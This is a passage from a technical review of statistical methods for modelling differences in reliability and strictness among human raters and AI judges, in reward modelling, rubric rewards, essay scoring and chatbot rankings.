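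Afsharrad and colleagues estimate the boundaries between grades from the data. They compute the probability of each grade as the difference between two cumulative curves, as in Samejima's model, but with the reward gap in place of the latent value. On several benchmarks, their reward models did as well as or better than those trained with the hand-chosen numbers. They also predicted the strength of held-out preferences to within one grade about 85% of the time. This is a gain in predicting labels, but the measure is fairly forgiving, since a model that calls a slight preference a tie is still within one grade.

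All raters share the same boundaries in this model. Giving each rater their own would make it very close to V-Dem's model. This need not add many parameters, because the boundaries for preferring A can mirror those for preferring B. With HelpSteer3-Preference's six grades, the model would then estimate two boundaries and one reliability per rater, compared with 30 parameters per rater in a Dawid–Skene table. A hierarchical version might be feasible with 20 or 30 comparisons per rater.

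Some slight preferences may be too unstable to be very useful. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response only 68.0% of the time. If every comparison were equally hard, a rater would pick their usual favourite about 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The researchers found preferences marked "slightly better" so inconsistent that they tested their models only on those marked "much better". A model with thresholds could have kept the slight preferences and treated them as weaker evidence.

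### Reliability does not cancel

Rater-specific versions of the Bradley–Terry model multiply the quality gap by the rater's reliability, β:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β × quality gap)

When the gap is 1, a rater with a β of 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and a rater with a β of 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. One choice by the more reliable rater gives about as much information about the gap as 42 choices by the other.

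A standard reward model gives both raters' choices equal weight. If each makes half of the comparisons, the better response wins 71.5% of them. The model fixes β at 1 for everyone, so its estimate of the gap is ln(0.715/0.285), or about 0.92. This is close to the true gap mainly because the two raters' average β happens to be close to 1. If the true gap is 3, the raters pick the better response 99.8% and 65% of the time, and the estimate is only 1.53. Pooling keeps the responses in the right order here but shrinks large gaps.

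The order can also be wrong if different raters judge different pairs. Suppose B is 1 point worse than A, and C is 3 points worse. Only the reliable rater compares A with B, and only the unreliable rater compares A with C.

| Comparison | True gap | Rater's β | A wins | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 2 | 88% | 2.0 |
| A and C | 3 | 0.2 | 65% | 0.6 |

The standard model scores C higher than B, although C is 2 points worse. Majority vote would not reveal the problem, because raters chose the better response most of the time in both rows.

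Reward models are rarely trained on many different comparisons of the same response. They generalise from features of the text, so unequal mixes of raters would change how much each feature counts. If careful specialists compare medical answers for accuracy and hurried crowd workers compare everyday replies for warmth, the reward model will learn large score gaps for differences in accuracy and small ones for differences in warmth. When it later scores a reply that is warm but slightly inaccurate, the weight it gives each quality will partly depend on which raters compared which responses. Assigning comparisons to raters at random prevents this, though large gaps would still be compressed.

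### One label per comparison

A majority vote can overrule an unreliable rater only if at least three people judge the same comparison. A single rater's label stands even if it is wrong, and two raters who disagree produce a tie.

Many preference datasets have few labels per comparison or do not record who gave them. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked for datasets that would allow comparisons between groups of raters. PRISM, which collected feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, has only one participant per conversation. HelpSteer2 provides combined scores without rater identities. MultiPref was more useful because two crowd workers and two screened experts labelled each of its 10,461 comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains on only one of these four labels per comparison to imitate typical data collection.

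Even MultiPref's four labels per comparison often do not settle which response is better. The two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of the comparisons. In the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers agreed with each other, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

A dataset with one label per comparison may still have many labels from each rater. PRISM gives each participant a stable code, and the median rater in the Community Alignment dataset made 67 comparisons, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). That could be enough to estimate a single reliability score for each rater, if something else can substitute for a second rater's label on the same comparison.

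### Learning reliability and rewards together

The reward model can supply that second opinion. It learns from the whole dataset which responses people tend to prefer, so it can predict the choice on a comparison that only one person has judged. Raters whose choices often contradict clear predictions get a lower β, which reduces their influence on the rewards. This works only if different raters judge material similar enough for the reward model to generalise from one rater's comparisons to another's.

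*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) derives how each choice changes the estimate of a rater's β. The change is proportional to the reward gap multiplied by the difference between the actual choice (1 or 0) and the predicted probability. If the current β is 1 and the gap is 2, the predicted probability of picking the better response is 0.88. Picking the better response then raises β by 0.24 units, and picking the worse one lowers it by 1.76. These changes cancel out on average if the rater picks the better response 88% of the time. When the two responses have nearly equal rewards, the choice barely affects β.

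An older model, Crowd-BT (2013), describes unreliable raters differently. It assumes that a rater reports the Bradley–Terry choice with probability η and the opposite choice otherwise:

P(A preferred to B) = η × logistic(gap) + (1 − η) × logistic(−gap)

A rater with an η of 0.9 and a rater with a β of 0.78 both pick the better response 68% of the time when the gap is 1. When the gap is 5, the first picks it 89% of the time and the second 98%. Crowd-BT therefore suits raters who sometimes click the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, while a low β suits raters who struggle with fine distinctions.

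Shejole and colleagues tested both kinds of model on comparisons with independently known answers. In the larger dataset, 4,091 raters judged which of two people looked older. Plain Bradley–Terry put 79.01% of pairs in the right order, Crowd-BT 79.17%, and their own model, which estimates β, 79.21%. In the smaller dataset, 624 raters judged which of two passages was harder to read, and the three models scored 68.04%, 70.02% and 69.59%, respectively.

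The gain on faces may be tiny because the people who built that dataset had already removed raters who failed questions with obvious answers. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44.4% of all raters, the plain model's accuracy fell much more than that of the models that estimate reliability. In simulations without reversed raters, however, these models did slightly worse than the plain model when data were sparse. These experiments ranked a fixed set of faces or passages and did not train a reward model that could score new text.

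Hosseini and colleagues trained a reward model for simulated robot-control tasks. They also let β be negative, so the model can reverse the choices of someone who consistently prefers the worse option, whereas V-Dem's model could only ignore that person. Without V-Dem's cut-off at zero, the data alone cannot show whether a set of rewards or its exact reverse is right, so the method relies on most raters being reliable. When they were, it chose correctly between the two in about 99% of synthetic tests. On four control tasks with noisy or reversed raters, robots trained with it behaved better than robots trained with three existing methods, though this result is for robots rather than chatbots.

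A rater's reliability may also depend on who they are. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) estimates β from information about the rater, such as age or other demographic characteristics. This allows a reliability estimate for someone with very few ratings, but only if those characteristics predict reliability. The PluriHarms results are not encouraging, since demographic and psychological traits explained little of the variation in harm ratings.

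The main practical benefit of Liu and colleagues' method is a confidence interval for each reward. Suppose one response has an estimated reward of 2.0, with an interval from 0.5 to 3.5, and another has 1.6, with an interval from 1.3 to 1.9. A system that picks the highest estimate would choose the first, while a cautious one would compare the lower limits and choose the second. Liu and colleagues report that the cautious rule selected better responses in several settings. That improvement shows the value of allowing for uncertainty, but it doesn't show that modelling differences between raters helped.

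### Weighting raters while training a language model

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test on chatbots. It applies Crowd-BT's idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The method estimates the probability that each label is correct. Suppose the language model currently implies a 30% chance that a rater chose the better response. The label has a 79% chance of being correct if the rater is right 90% of the time, but only a 39% chance if the rater is right 60% of the time. In the second case, training favours the response that the rater rejected. The method then re-estimates each rater's reliability as the average of these probabilities over that rater's labels, and repeats the process.

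Cao and colleagues trained two models on MultiPref, with a separate reliability for each of its 227 raters. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate was 41.1%, compared with 36.7% under ordinary DPO. Mistral-7B's was 31.8%, compared with 28.8%.

The trained models behaved better, but this may have little to do with differences between raters. Cao and colleagues also trained on data without rater identities, using one reliability for the whole dataset. The win rate still rose, from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama and from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from treating individual labels as possibly wrong when the model assigns them a low probability. Training on MultiPref with a single shared reliability would show how much estimating each rater's reliability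 separately adds. The method is also sensitive to its settings. In one test on Mistral, changing the starting reliability from 0.9 to 0.99 lowered the win rate from 35.5% to 30.9%, a bigger change than either gain on MultiPref.

Letting the model being trained help decide which labels are correct carries a further risk. If it starts out favouring long, confident answers, raters who correctly reject them will look unreliable, and their labels will count for less. Cao and colleagues prove that their method recovers each rater's true reliability if the model's predictions already match people's real preferences. They acknowledge that it might fail if the starting model is badly misaligned, but saw no sign of this in their experiments, which began with models already trained to follow instructions. Like V-Dem's model, the method could also misclassify a consistent minority view as carelessness.

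### PEBS: adjusting rewards to each rater's scale

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its output afterwards. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. The method applies to numerical scores and gives each rater a straight line, as in Aldrich–McKelvey scaling, with the reward in place of the latent value:

score = offset + slope × reward + error

A lenient rater has a high offset. PEBS corrects for differences in how raters use the scale but not for differences in their reliability, because it does not estimate a separate error size for each rater.

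The method first fits a line to each rater's scores. It then estimates how much raters really differ, by taking the variance of the fitted slopes and offsets and subtracting the part due to chance. Finally, it pulls each rater's slope and offset towards the average for all raters. The weight on the rater's own estimate is:

weight = variance between raters / (variance between raters + sampling variance of the estimate)

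On PRISM's 100-point scale, Raj estimates a variance of 115.7 between raters' offsets and a typical error of 23.5 points. For a rater with six scores, the sampling variance of the offset is about 23.5²/6, or 92, which gives a weight of 0.56. If that rater's scores are 20 points above average, PEBS treats the rater as about 11 points more lenient than average. With 20 scores, that figure would be about 16 points.

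Raj trained a reward model based on Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B on 26,876 preference pairs from PRISM. Raj then fitted lines for 1,394 raters with at least six scores each and used the lines to predict scores left out of the fitting. The table shows the typical size of the prediction errors (their root mean square).

| Adjustment | Error, in points | Change from shared line |
|---|---|---|
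| None | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for all raters | 25.52 | |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| PEBS | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Separate lines provide most of the improvement, and shrinkage adds a little more. Shrinkage matters most when raters have few scores. PEBS needs about five scores per rater to beat the shared line, while unshrunk lines need about 20. With only three scores per rater, PEBS does worse than the shared line.

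Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. PEBS thus mainly corrects for severity. Adding the same offset to two responses' rewards, or multiplying both by the same positive slope, doesn't change which is higher. Raj's adjusted and unadjusted rewards both predicted 68.34% of the pairs correctly.

The adjustment improved the predicted probabilities. The average Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, although the loss on the median pair hardly changed. In this model the improvement must come from the slopes, because an offset cancels when the same rater judges both responses. Raj instead attributes it to a minority of raters with unusual offsets.

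The headline figure also depends on how the data is split. Scores from the same conversation tend to be similar, so held-out scores are easier to predict when other scores from that conversation were used for fitting. When Raj held out whole conversations, error fell by 5.88%. P-GenRM, a rival method that groups similar users and uses more computation per prediction, reduced error by 8.13% on the same test.

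PEBS also reduced the error on PluriHarms' harm ratings by 9.66%, but reduced it by only 0.47% on MultiPref's graded preferences. Raj's formula had predicted a 17.96% reduction for MultiPref, and Raj attributes the gap to the formula's assumption that scores follow a normal distribution. The gap may also arise because MultiPref's labels are comparisons, so a constant offset would reflect a tendency to favour the first or second response rather than strictness.

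The method can increase error if the rewards are poor. In one experiment, Raj treated HelpSteer2's five quality scores as if they came from five raters. This tests the procedure, though it doesn't measure differences between people. The error fell by about 42% for a reward model based on Microsoft's Phi-3 and rose by 171% for one based on Llama-3-8B, whose predictions were bunched in a narrow range.

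Two further experiments concern trained language models. In the first, Raj used reinforcement learning to train a model on either raw or PEBS-adjusted rewards. Training on the raw rewards collapsed once the model had moved far enough from its starting point, while training on the adjusted rewards did not. Rescaling rewards can have much the same effect as changing the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a run with raw rewards and a stronger penalty would be a useful comparison.

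In the second, Raj relabelled the preference pairs using PEBS-adjusted rewards and trained new models on them. Accuracy on pairs from unseen raters rose by 8.81 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 12.90 for Mistral-7B. But if relabelling means choosing the response with the higher adjusted reward, the unadjusted rewards would give almost exactly the same labels. The gain would then come from replacing people's noisy choices with the reward model's predictions rather than from correcting for each rater's scale.

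The strongest evidence for PEBS is that it predicts a rater's own future scores better, which is useful to a developer who wants to know what a particular person would say. However, it made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters, and better predictions do not show that the adjusted scores are closer to the true quality of the responses. Because PEBS pulls raters with few ratings most strongly towards the average, Raj recommends checking its effect on minority groups.

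### Rubric rewards from item response theory

Some developers replace overall preferences with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. An AI judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted share of the criteria met. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory to combine these verdicts. Its model describes criteria but not raters, and a single AI judge, GPT-5.5, supplies every verdict.

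Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and a response of quality z meets it with probability F(a(z − b)), where F is the cumulative normal curve. A neural network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and criterion, so the method can handle criteria it has not seen. The reward is the value of z that best fits all the verdicts, given a normal prior centred on 0.

Two responses that meet the same number of criteria can therefore receive different rewards. Suppose three criteria are worth equal points, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 and a discrimination of 1 each, and the starting distribution has a standard deviation of 1. A response that fails only the hardest criterion gets a reward of about 0.34. One that fails only the easiest gets about 0.25, because a good response would be unlikely to fail it. Adding up points would give both the same reward.

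Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, with each kind of reward. Averaged over four datasets, the model trained with their method met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than the one trained with the points reward. On hard criteria in medicine and science, the gain was between 2.8 and 5.6 percentage points. Each of these gains came from a single training run and relied on an AI judge's verdicts. The method can also save money by choosing the most informative criteria to judge. With half the criteria, it came within 0.1 points of the standard method with all of them.

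Estimating each criterion's discrimination did little to improve predictions of verdicts. The researchers hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the others. On a measure where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the full model scored 79.5, and a version that gave every criterion the same discrimination scored 79.4. Predicting from the average of the other verdicts scored 69.3, so most of the improvement came from knowing which criteria were difficult.

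*RAR^2* (2026) estimates a different kind of reliability by having an AI judge apply the same criterion to each response several times. A criterion is reliable if most of the variation in its average verdicts comes from stable differences between responses, rather than from the judge changing its verdict on the same response. If the judge is always too strict about a criterion, repetition will not reveal it, and Yazdani and colleagues' model will estimate that the criterion is difficult. Distinguishing a strict judge from a difficult criterion requires verdicts from more than one judge, or from people.

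## Scoring AI systems with human raters and AI judges

To compare finished systems, developers average ratings over many responses, which cancels out much of the random error. Differences between raters can still distort the result if a strict rater scores more of one system's responses than another's. AI judges can avoid this because they are cheap enough to score every response, but they may share mistakes that averaging does not remove.

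### Re-ranking nineteen sources of summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed 6,312 ratings from an OpenAI dataset comparing 19 sources of news summaries, and found that correcting for rater differences changed which AI system came first. Fifteen trained raters had scored the summaries on a seven-point scale for coverage of the article, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. By average rating, T5 ranked first among the AI systems, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained on human feedback.

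Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish then fitted a many-facet Rasch model in which severe raters give lower scores. Their version also gives each rater separate steps between categories, so it can represent a rater who avoids the ends of the scale. In the corrected ranking, two systems trained on human feedback came first and second, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. The researchers conclude that relying on average ratings might lead a developer to choose the wrong system.

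The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a strict rater would have lowered every system's scores by about the same amount. Correcting for severity could therefore change little.

The order may instead have changed because the researchers fitted a separate model for each source, with its own zero point and its own estimate of every rater's severity. If a rater notices errors in one system's summaries that other raters miss, that system's model can attribute the low scores to the rater's severity and raise the system's score, even though the rater was right. One of the systems trained on human feedback also moved from third to second in a model with no rater effects, so differences between raters cannot explain the whole change.

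The raters also agreed only weakly. Agreement on 371 summaries with at least two raters ranged from 0.31 to 0.50 across the criteria, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers attribute this partly to the many top scores, which left little variation to agree about. They call the analysis a proof of concept, and they had no independent evidence of which ranking was right. New raters could provide such evidence by comparing T5's summaries side by side with those of the two systems that overtook it.

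In other projects, there is little difference between raters to correct. Shin, Li and colleagues, in *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, had two experts judge 249 replies from an AI programming tutor. They estimated almost no difference in severity between the experts. The criteria differed much more, since the tutor was worse at identifying and locating a student's mistake than at giving accurate guidance.

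### Combining five AI judges

Ahn tested whether an ordinal item response model improves on averaging when AI judges rate every case. The method, AGORA, estimates thresholds and a reliability for each judge on each criterion. It also learns how the criteria are related, so a summary's coherence ratings can help estimate its relevance.

Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from a set of ten language models. The panels rated news summaries, chatbot replies and English-to-German translations. Ahn then measured how closely each method's ranking of the cases matched human ratings, which AGORA had not used. In the table, a score of 1 would mean the two orders were identical.

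| Method | Summaries, 50 cases | Summaries, all 1,600 | Dialogue, 50 cases | Dialogue, all 360 | Translation, 50 cases | Translation, all 19,725 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest rating | 0.536 | 0.558 | 0.718 | 0.705 | 0.439 | 0.438 |
| Thresholds only | 0.527 | 0.551 | 0.713 | 0.703 | 0.445 | 0.435 |
| Thresholds and reliability | 0.540 | 0.564 | 0.723 | 0.718 | 0.450 | 0.439 |
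| Full AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

AGORA's gains over the mean are small, but it did better in at least 95% of the panels on every benchmark, at both sizes.

Estimating thresholds alone changed the correlation by between −0.002 and 0.009. A small change is expected when every judge rates every case, because strictness then has little effect on the order of the cases. Estimating reliability as well raised the correlation by a further 0.004 to 0.015, because a judge whose ratings track quality poorly still adds noise in this design. The experiment therefore supports weighting judges by reliability, but it does not test how much a threshold correction would help if different judges rated different cases.

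Simpler methods achieve part of AGORA's improvement over the mean. Dropping each case's highest and lowest rating gave two-thirds of that improvement on 50 summaries, but helped much less with dialogue and not at all on 50 translations. Removing the judge who agreed least with the others raised the correlation on 50 summaries to 0.538 and did slightly better than AGORA on 50 translations.

Choosing a good judge can matter as much as combining several. The model Gemma 4 31B scored 0.566 by itself on the full set of summaries, almost the same as the average AGORA panel. However, a developer would need some human ratings to know to choose that model, while AGORA can be used without any.

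AGORA's advantage over the mean is much larger when some judges are useless. Ahn added eight judges who answered at random to panels of five or seven. On 50 summaries, the mean's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.523 to 0.410, while AGORA's fell only from 0.550 to 0.548. Few developers would knowingly use so many bad judges, but the result shows that the model can identify bad judges without an answer key if their errors are unrelated.

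### How many cases a reliability model needs

Estimating reliability introduces errors of its own, so it pays off only with enough cases. Ahn measures accuracy as the squared correlation between a method's scores and the latent values. The mean falls short of the best possible accuracy by some amount Δ, however many cases there are. AGORA's shortfall comes from errors in its estimates of the judges and shrinks as the number of cases N grows, to roughly κ/N, where κ depends on the panel. The two are equal at the break-even size:

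N = κ/Δ

Suppose five judges' ratings have correlations of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 with the latent value. The best weights give the strongest judge nearly five times as much influence as the weakest and reach an accuracy of 0.793. The mean reaches 0.744, so Δ is about 0.049. κ is about 1.3 by Ahn's approximation, so the break-even size is about 27 cases.

If the correlations ranged only from 0.5 to 0.7, Δ would be about 0.012 and the break-even size would be almost 110 cases. Halving the spread roughly quadruples the number of cases required, because accuracy peaks at the best weights, and a departure half as large from that peak lowers accuracy by only about a quarter as much. Equal weights are therefore almost ideal for similar judges, and a model needs many cases before its own errors become smaller than the tiny loss from using equal weights.

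A method that does better on average can still do worse on a particular dataset. When Ahn simulated the first panel, AGORA beat the mean in 47% of datasets with 25 cases and 96% of those with 100. With 25 real cases, it beat the mean for eight of ten panels on summaries and nine of ten on dialogue, but only four of ten on translation, where the judges were most alike. With 50 translations, it beat the mean for nine of the ten panels.

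A developer can estimate the break-even size without human ratings by fitting the model, simulating new ratings from it, and comparing the two methods on the simulated data. Ahn did this for ten panels per benchmark and got break-even sizes of 10 to 25 cases. The procedure assumes the model is right, including its assumption that judges' errors are independent.

### Strict and lenient AI judges

Rank correlations don't show differences in severity, which can be large among AI judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 AI judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays. Sunkavalli set the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data, which makes it harder to report only favorable results.

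On the Brazilian exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient AI judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest averaged 189 points below them. All 12 judges still had similar correlations with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), because a constant offset does not affect a correlation. For the English essays, two trained human raters differed in their average scores by at most 1% of the scale, while the strictest and most lenient of the 11 AI judges differed by 15% to 33%. The range tends to be wider for 11 judges than for two, but the AI judges' severities still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters' when Sunkavalli compared standard deviations.

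Measuring these differences hardly required a model, because every judge scored every Brazilian essay. Ranking the judges by average score gave the same order of severity as two versions of a many-facet Rasch model. Sunkavalli describes the model as convenient rather than necessary in such a design.

Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity changes which judges agree best with people. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places in the ranking, but the largest change was 0.029 on the agreement scale, well below the 0.107 that could arise by chance. The test could detect only changes larger than about 0.11, so it does not rule out smaller ones.

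A judge's severity has much larger effects when a score has to reach a fixed mark. If the human scores are taken as correct, Amazon's Nova Lite, a strict judge, wrongly failed 56% of all the essays at a pass mark of 600. Sunkavalli then used 100 essays with human scores to estimate how far the judge's scores fell below the human ones on average, and added that amount to its other scores. The judge then wrongly failed only 10% of essays, but wrongly passed 16%. Adding the same amount to every score corrects the judge's general strictness but not its mistakes about which essays are better. A developer who blocks every reply above a certain harm score faces the same problem.

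A small human sample provides most of the benefit. Averaged over the judges, the typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with ten human-scored essays and to 160 with 100. But an offset estimated for one task may not apply to another. When Sunkavalli reworded the English instructions, the ranking of the judges by severity changed considerably. On two of the four English essay questions, the judges were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones, a pattern that a single offset cannot correct.

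A new version of a judge can also be harsher or more lenient than the old one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched versions halfway through an evaluation would see scores fall sharply even if quality had not changed. Scoring 20 old essays with both versions would have detected four of the five version changes in the study at least 86% of the time. The fifth change shifted scores by only 19 points and would take about 100 essays to detect reliably.

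### AI judges on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol asked whether AI judges use a detailed harm scale the way people do. They had nine language models rate 5,990 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus on the corpus's ten criteria, then fitted a many-facet Rasch model to the AI ratings alone. The resulting scores ranked the comments much as the human-based scores did, with a correlation of 0.916.

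The close match hid problems with several criteria. In this kind of model, a threshold is the point at which two neighbouring answers are equally likely, and the estimated thresholds can be in the wrong order. If the threshold between "disagree" and "neutral" is higher than the one between "neutral" and "agree", "neutral" is not the most likely answer at any level of hate. The AI judges' thresholds were in the wrong order on the criteria for dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

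They still agreed closely on violence, at 0.758 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Judges can agree well on a badly designed scale if they all skip the same middle answers. The same warning would not appear in V-Dem's model, because it keeps the thresholds in order and would just place those around an unused category close together.

Sachdeva and Boudol compared the severity of AI judges and people by placing the judges on the human scale, using 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings. All nine judges were less severe than the median person, which in this model means they reported hate more readily. In a larger set of 33 language models, more capable models tended to report less hate, with a correlation of 0.52 between capability and severity.

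Giving each AI judge a single severity estimate misses much of how its ratings differ from people's. The AI judges were especially quick to apply the overall label "hate speech", but most were slower to say that a comment dehumanised a group or called for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the judges read the most serious criteria more literally. Reversing the order of the questions cut one judge's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers by nearly half, although the effect of order was statistically significant only for the four least capable judges.

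Severity also varied with the group a comment targeted. All nine judges reported more hate in comments about Muslims than the model predicted, and most reported less in comments about gay people. Because these differences are measured against the original human scores, they may reflect the biases of the AI judges, the human raters, or both.

The cases that are difficult for AI judges also differ from those that are difficult for people. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one many-facet Rasch model to people's ratings of 1,600 summaries and another to ratings of the same summaries by 17 fairly small language models. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37, but at 0.69 when the researchers kept only the three expert raters and the seven largest AI judges.

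They then measured how far each summary's ratings were from the model's predictions, as a sign of how hard it was to judge. This measure had a correlation of only 0.09 even between the experts and the larger AI judges. The AI judges had particular trouble deciding whether a summary was consistent with its source, while people had more trouble with coherence. Developers sometimes save money by sending people only the cases on which AI judges disagree. These results suggest that this would miss many cases that people find difficult, though stronger AI judges might do better.

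### Errors that AI judges share

AI judges may learn from similar data and develop similar preferences, such as for long answers or a certain style. Their errors are then correlated, which limits how much adding judges can reduce the panel's error. Suppose each judge's error has a variance of 1 and any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the panel's average error is 0.6 with five judges and 0.505 with 100, and it never falls below 0.5. A model that assumes independent errors would give variances of 0.2 and 0.01, so its uncertainty intervals would be far too narrow.

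Shared errors can also distort estimates of reliability. Suppose that four judges share errors in this way and a fifth makes equally large errors for unrelated reasons. All five are equally accurate. But if the cases' quality also has a variance of 1, the ratings of any two of the four have a correlation of 0.75, while the fifth judge's ratings have a correlation of only 0.5 with each of theirs. A model that infers reliability from agreement will therefore rank the fifth judge as the least reliable.

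| Method | Fifth judge's weight relative to each of the others | Squared correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability model assuming independent errors | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.69 |
| Best possible weights | 2.5 | 0.72 |

The fifth judge should count for more than any other because it provides information that the others do not. The reliability model does the opposite and is less accurate than the mean as a result. If all the quantities are normally distributed, more data from these judges would not reveal the mistake, because four good judges and one poor one could produce exactly the same correlations.

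Ahn's results suggest that shared errors are not always this damaging. On each benchmark, 39 to 46 panels contained two models from the same family, and AGORA still beat the mean in about 96% of these panels. But a pair is a milder test than a group of four, and Ahn acknowledges that AGORA inherits any bias that all the judges share.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate quality from other influences that judges share. The method starts from the correlation between each pair of judges' scores, after accounting for what the pair has in common with the rest of the panel. It looks for a few hidden factors that affect many judges at once, and for a small number of direct links between particular judges. One factor might represent quality and another a preference for long answers. The method then weights the judges by how strongly their scores reflect the quality factor.

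The method still needs a rule for identifying which factor is quality. By default, the version for numerical scores chooses the factor that explains the most shared variation. If length affected all the judges' scores more than quality did, this rule would choose length. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues suggest either choosing the factor that influences the judges most evenly or checking the factors against a small set of human ratings. If length influenced every judge equally, only the human ratings would help.

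Zhao and colleagues report that CARE reduced error by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. In Ahn's tests, CARE without human ratings was no better than the mean on sets of 50 cases and slightly better on the full datasets. AGORA did better than CARE in all six comparisons, even though it does not account for shared errors. Separating several factors probably takes more data than 50 cases provide, and a panel of five has few correlations to use.

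When judges share errors, a unanimous yes-or-no verdict is weaker evidence than it would be from independent judges. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, and safe and unsafe replies are equally common, three "unsafe" votes make the odds 64 to 1 that a reply is unsafe. If the three judges always give the same verdict, the odds are only 4 to 1.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a model from physics to account for dependence between AI judges' votes. An Ising model has one parameter for each judge's tendency to vote "yes" and one for each pair's tendency to vote "yes" together. If the pair parameters are the same for safe and unsafe replies, the best rule for combining the votes is still a weighted vote, with weights adjusted for the dependence. Otherwise, the best rule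 also depends on which judges agree.

In an extreme example, judges split evenly on safe replies but all vote the same way on unsafe ones, sometimes for "safe" and sometimes for "unsafe". Each judge alone is right half the time, so a method that assumes independence can't use the votes to tell safe replies from unsafe ones. Someone who noticed the pattern would treat any near-unanimous vote as a sign of an unsafe reply. Balasubramanian and colleagues proved that even when every judge is better than chance, the error rate of the best rule for combining votes can approach zero as the panel grows while the error rate of the method that assumes independence does not.

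With six AI judges, their approach did better than the classical methods on three real datasets, which covered relevance, toxicity and summaries. But the number of pairs grows quickly as judges are added. Six judges form 15 pairs, and a model that treats safe and unsafe replies separately needs 30 parameters for the pairs alone.

As with V-Dem's experts, the ratings alone cannot reveal an error that affects every rater equally. A developer could have people rate a random sample of cases and look for features, such as length, that predict where the AI panel's scores differ from the human ones. People also have biases, so a sample rated by people with time to check the facts would be more useful than a larger one rated in a hurry.

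### Voter ability in chatbot rankings

Public rankings such as Arena's depend on visitors' votes, and some visitors may vote carelessly or try to promote a favourite. *am-ELO* (2025) describes a ranking method that estimates each voter's ability together with the systems' scores. The method removes voters whose estimated ability is negative or below a chosen minimum. The paper also suggests that ranking sites could reward voters in proportion to their estimated ability.

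Ability here means agreement with the overall ranking, which is not the same as good judgment. Suppose 90% of voters use chatbots for conversation and prefer system A, while 10% use them for programming and prefer system B. If the same split appears across many systems, the programmers will tend to vote against the overall ranking, and the method may remove them. A's share of the vote would then rise from 90% to 100%, although the programmers were right about their own needs. Paying voters for ability would also encourage them to guess what is popular.

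Estimating each voter's ability may bring modest benefits when a site pairs systems at random, because careless votes then mainly shrink the gaps between scores. People who promote one system do more harm, but a single ability score may not be enough to identify them. Someone who always votes for a favourite and judges every other comparison honestly will still agree with the overall ranking most of the time.

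Ahn's tests offer indirect evidence on whether estimating judges' reliability helps with comparisons. Ahn converted the AI judges' ratings into choices between pairs of cases, then compared a plain Bradley–Terry model with one that also estimates each judge's reliability. The model with reliability estimates matched human ratings better in five of six tests, by 0.001 to 0.015, but did worse by 0.010 on the full set of translations. Each of those judges supplied many comparisons. A model has little basis for estimating the reliability of a site visitor who votes only a few times, and the site has to recognise returning visitors to estimate it at all.

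Separate rankings for conversation and programming would address the disagreement between the two groups more directly. A site could then estimate each rater's ability within each ranking, where a low score would more likely indicate carelessness.
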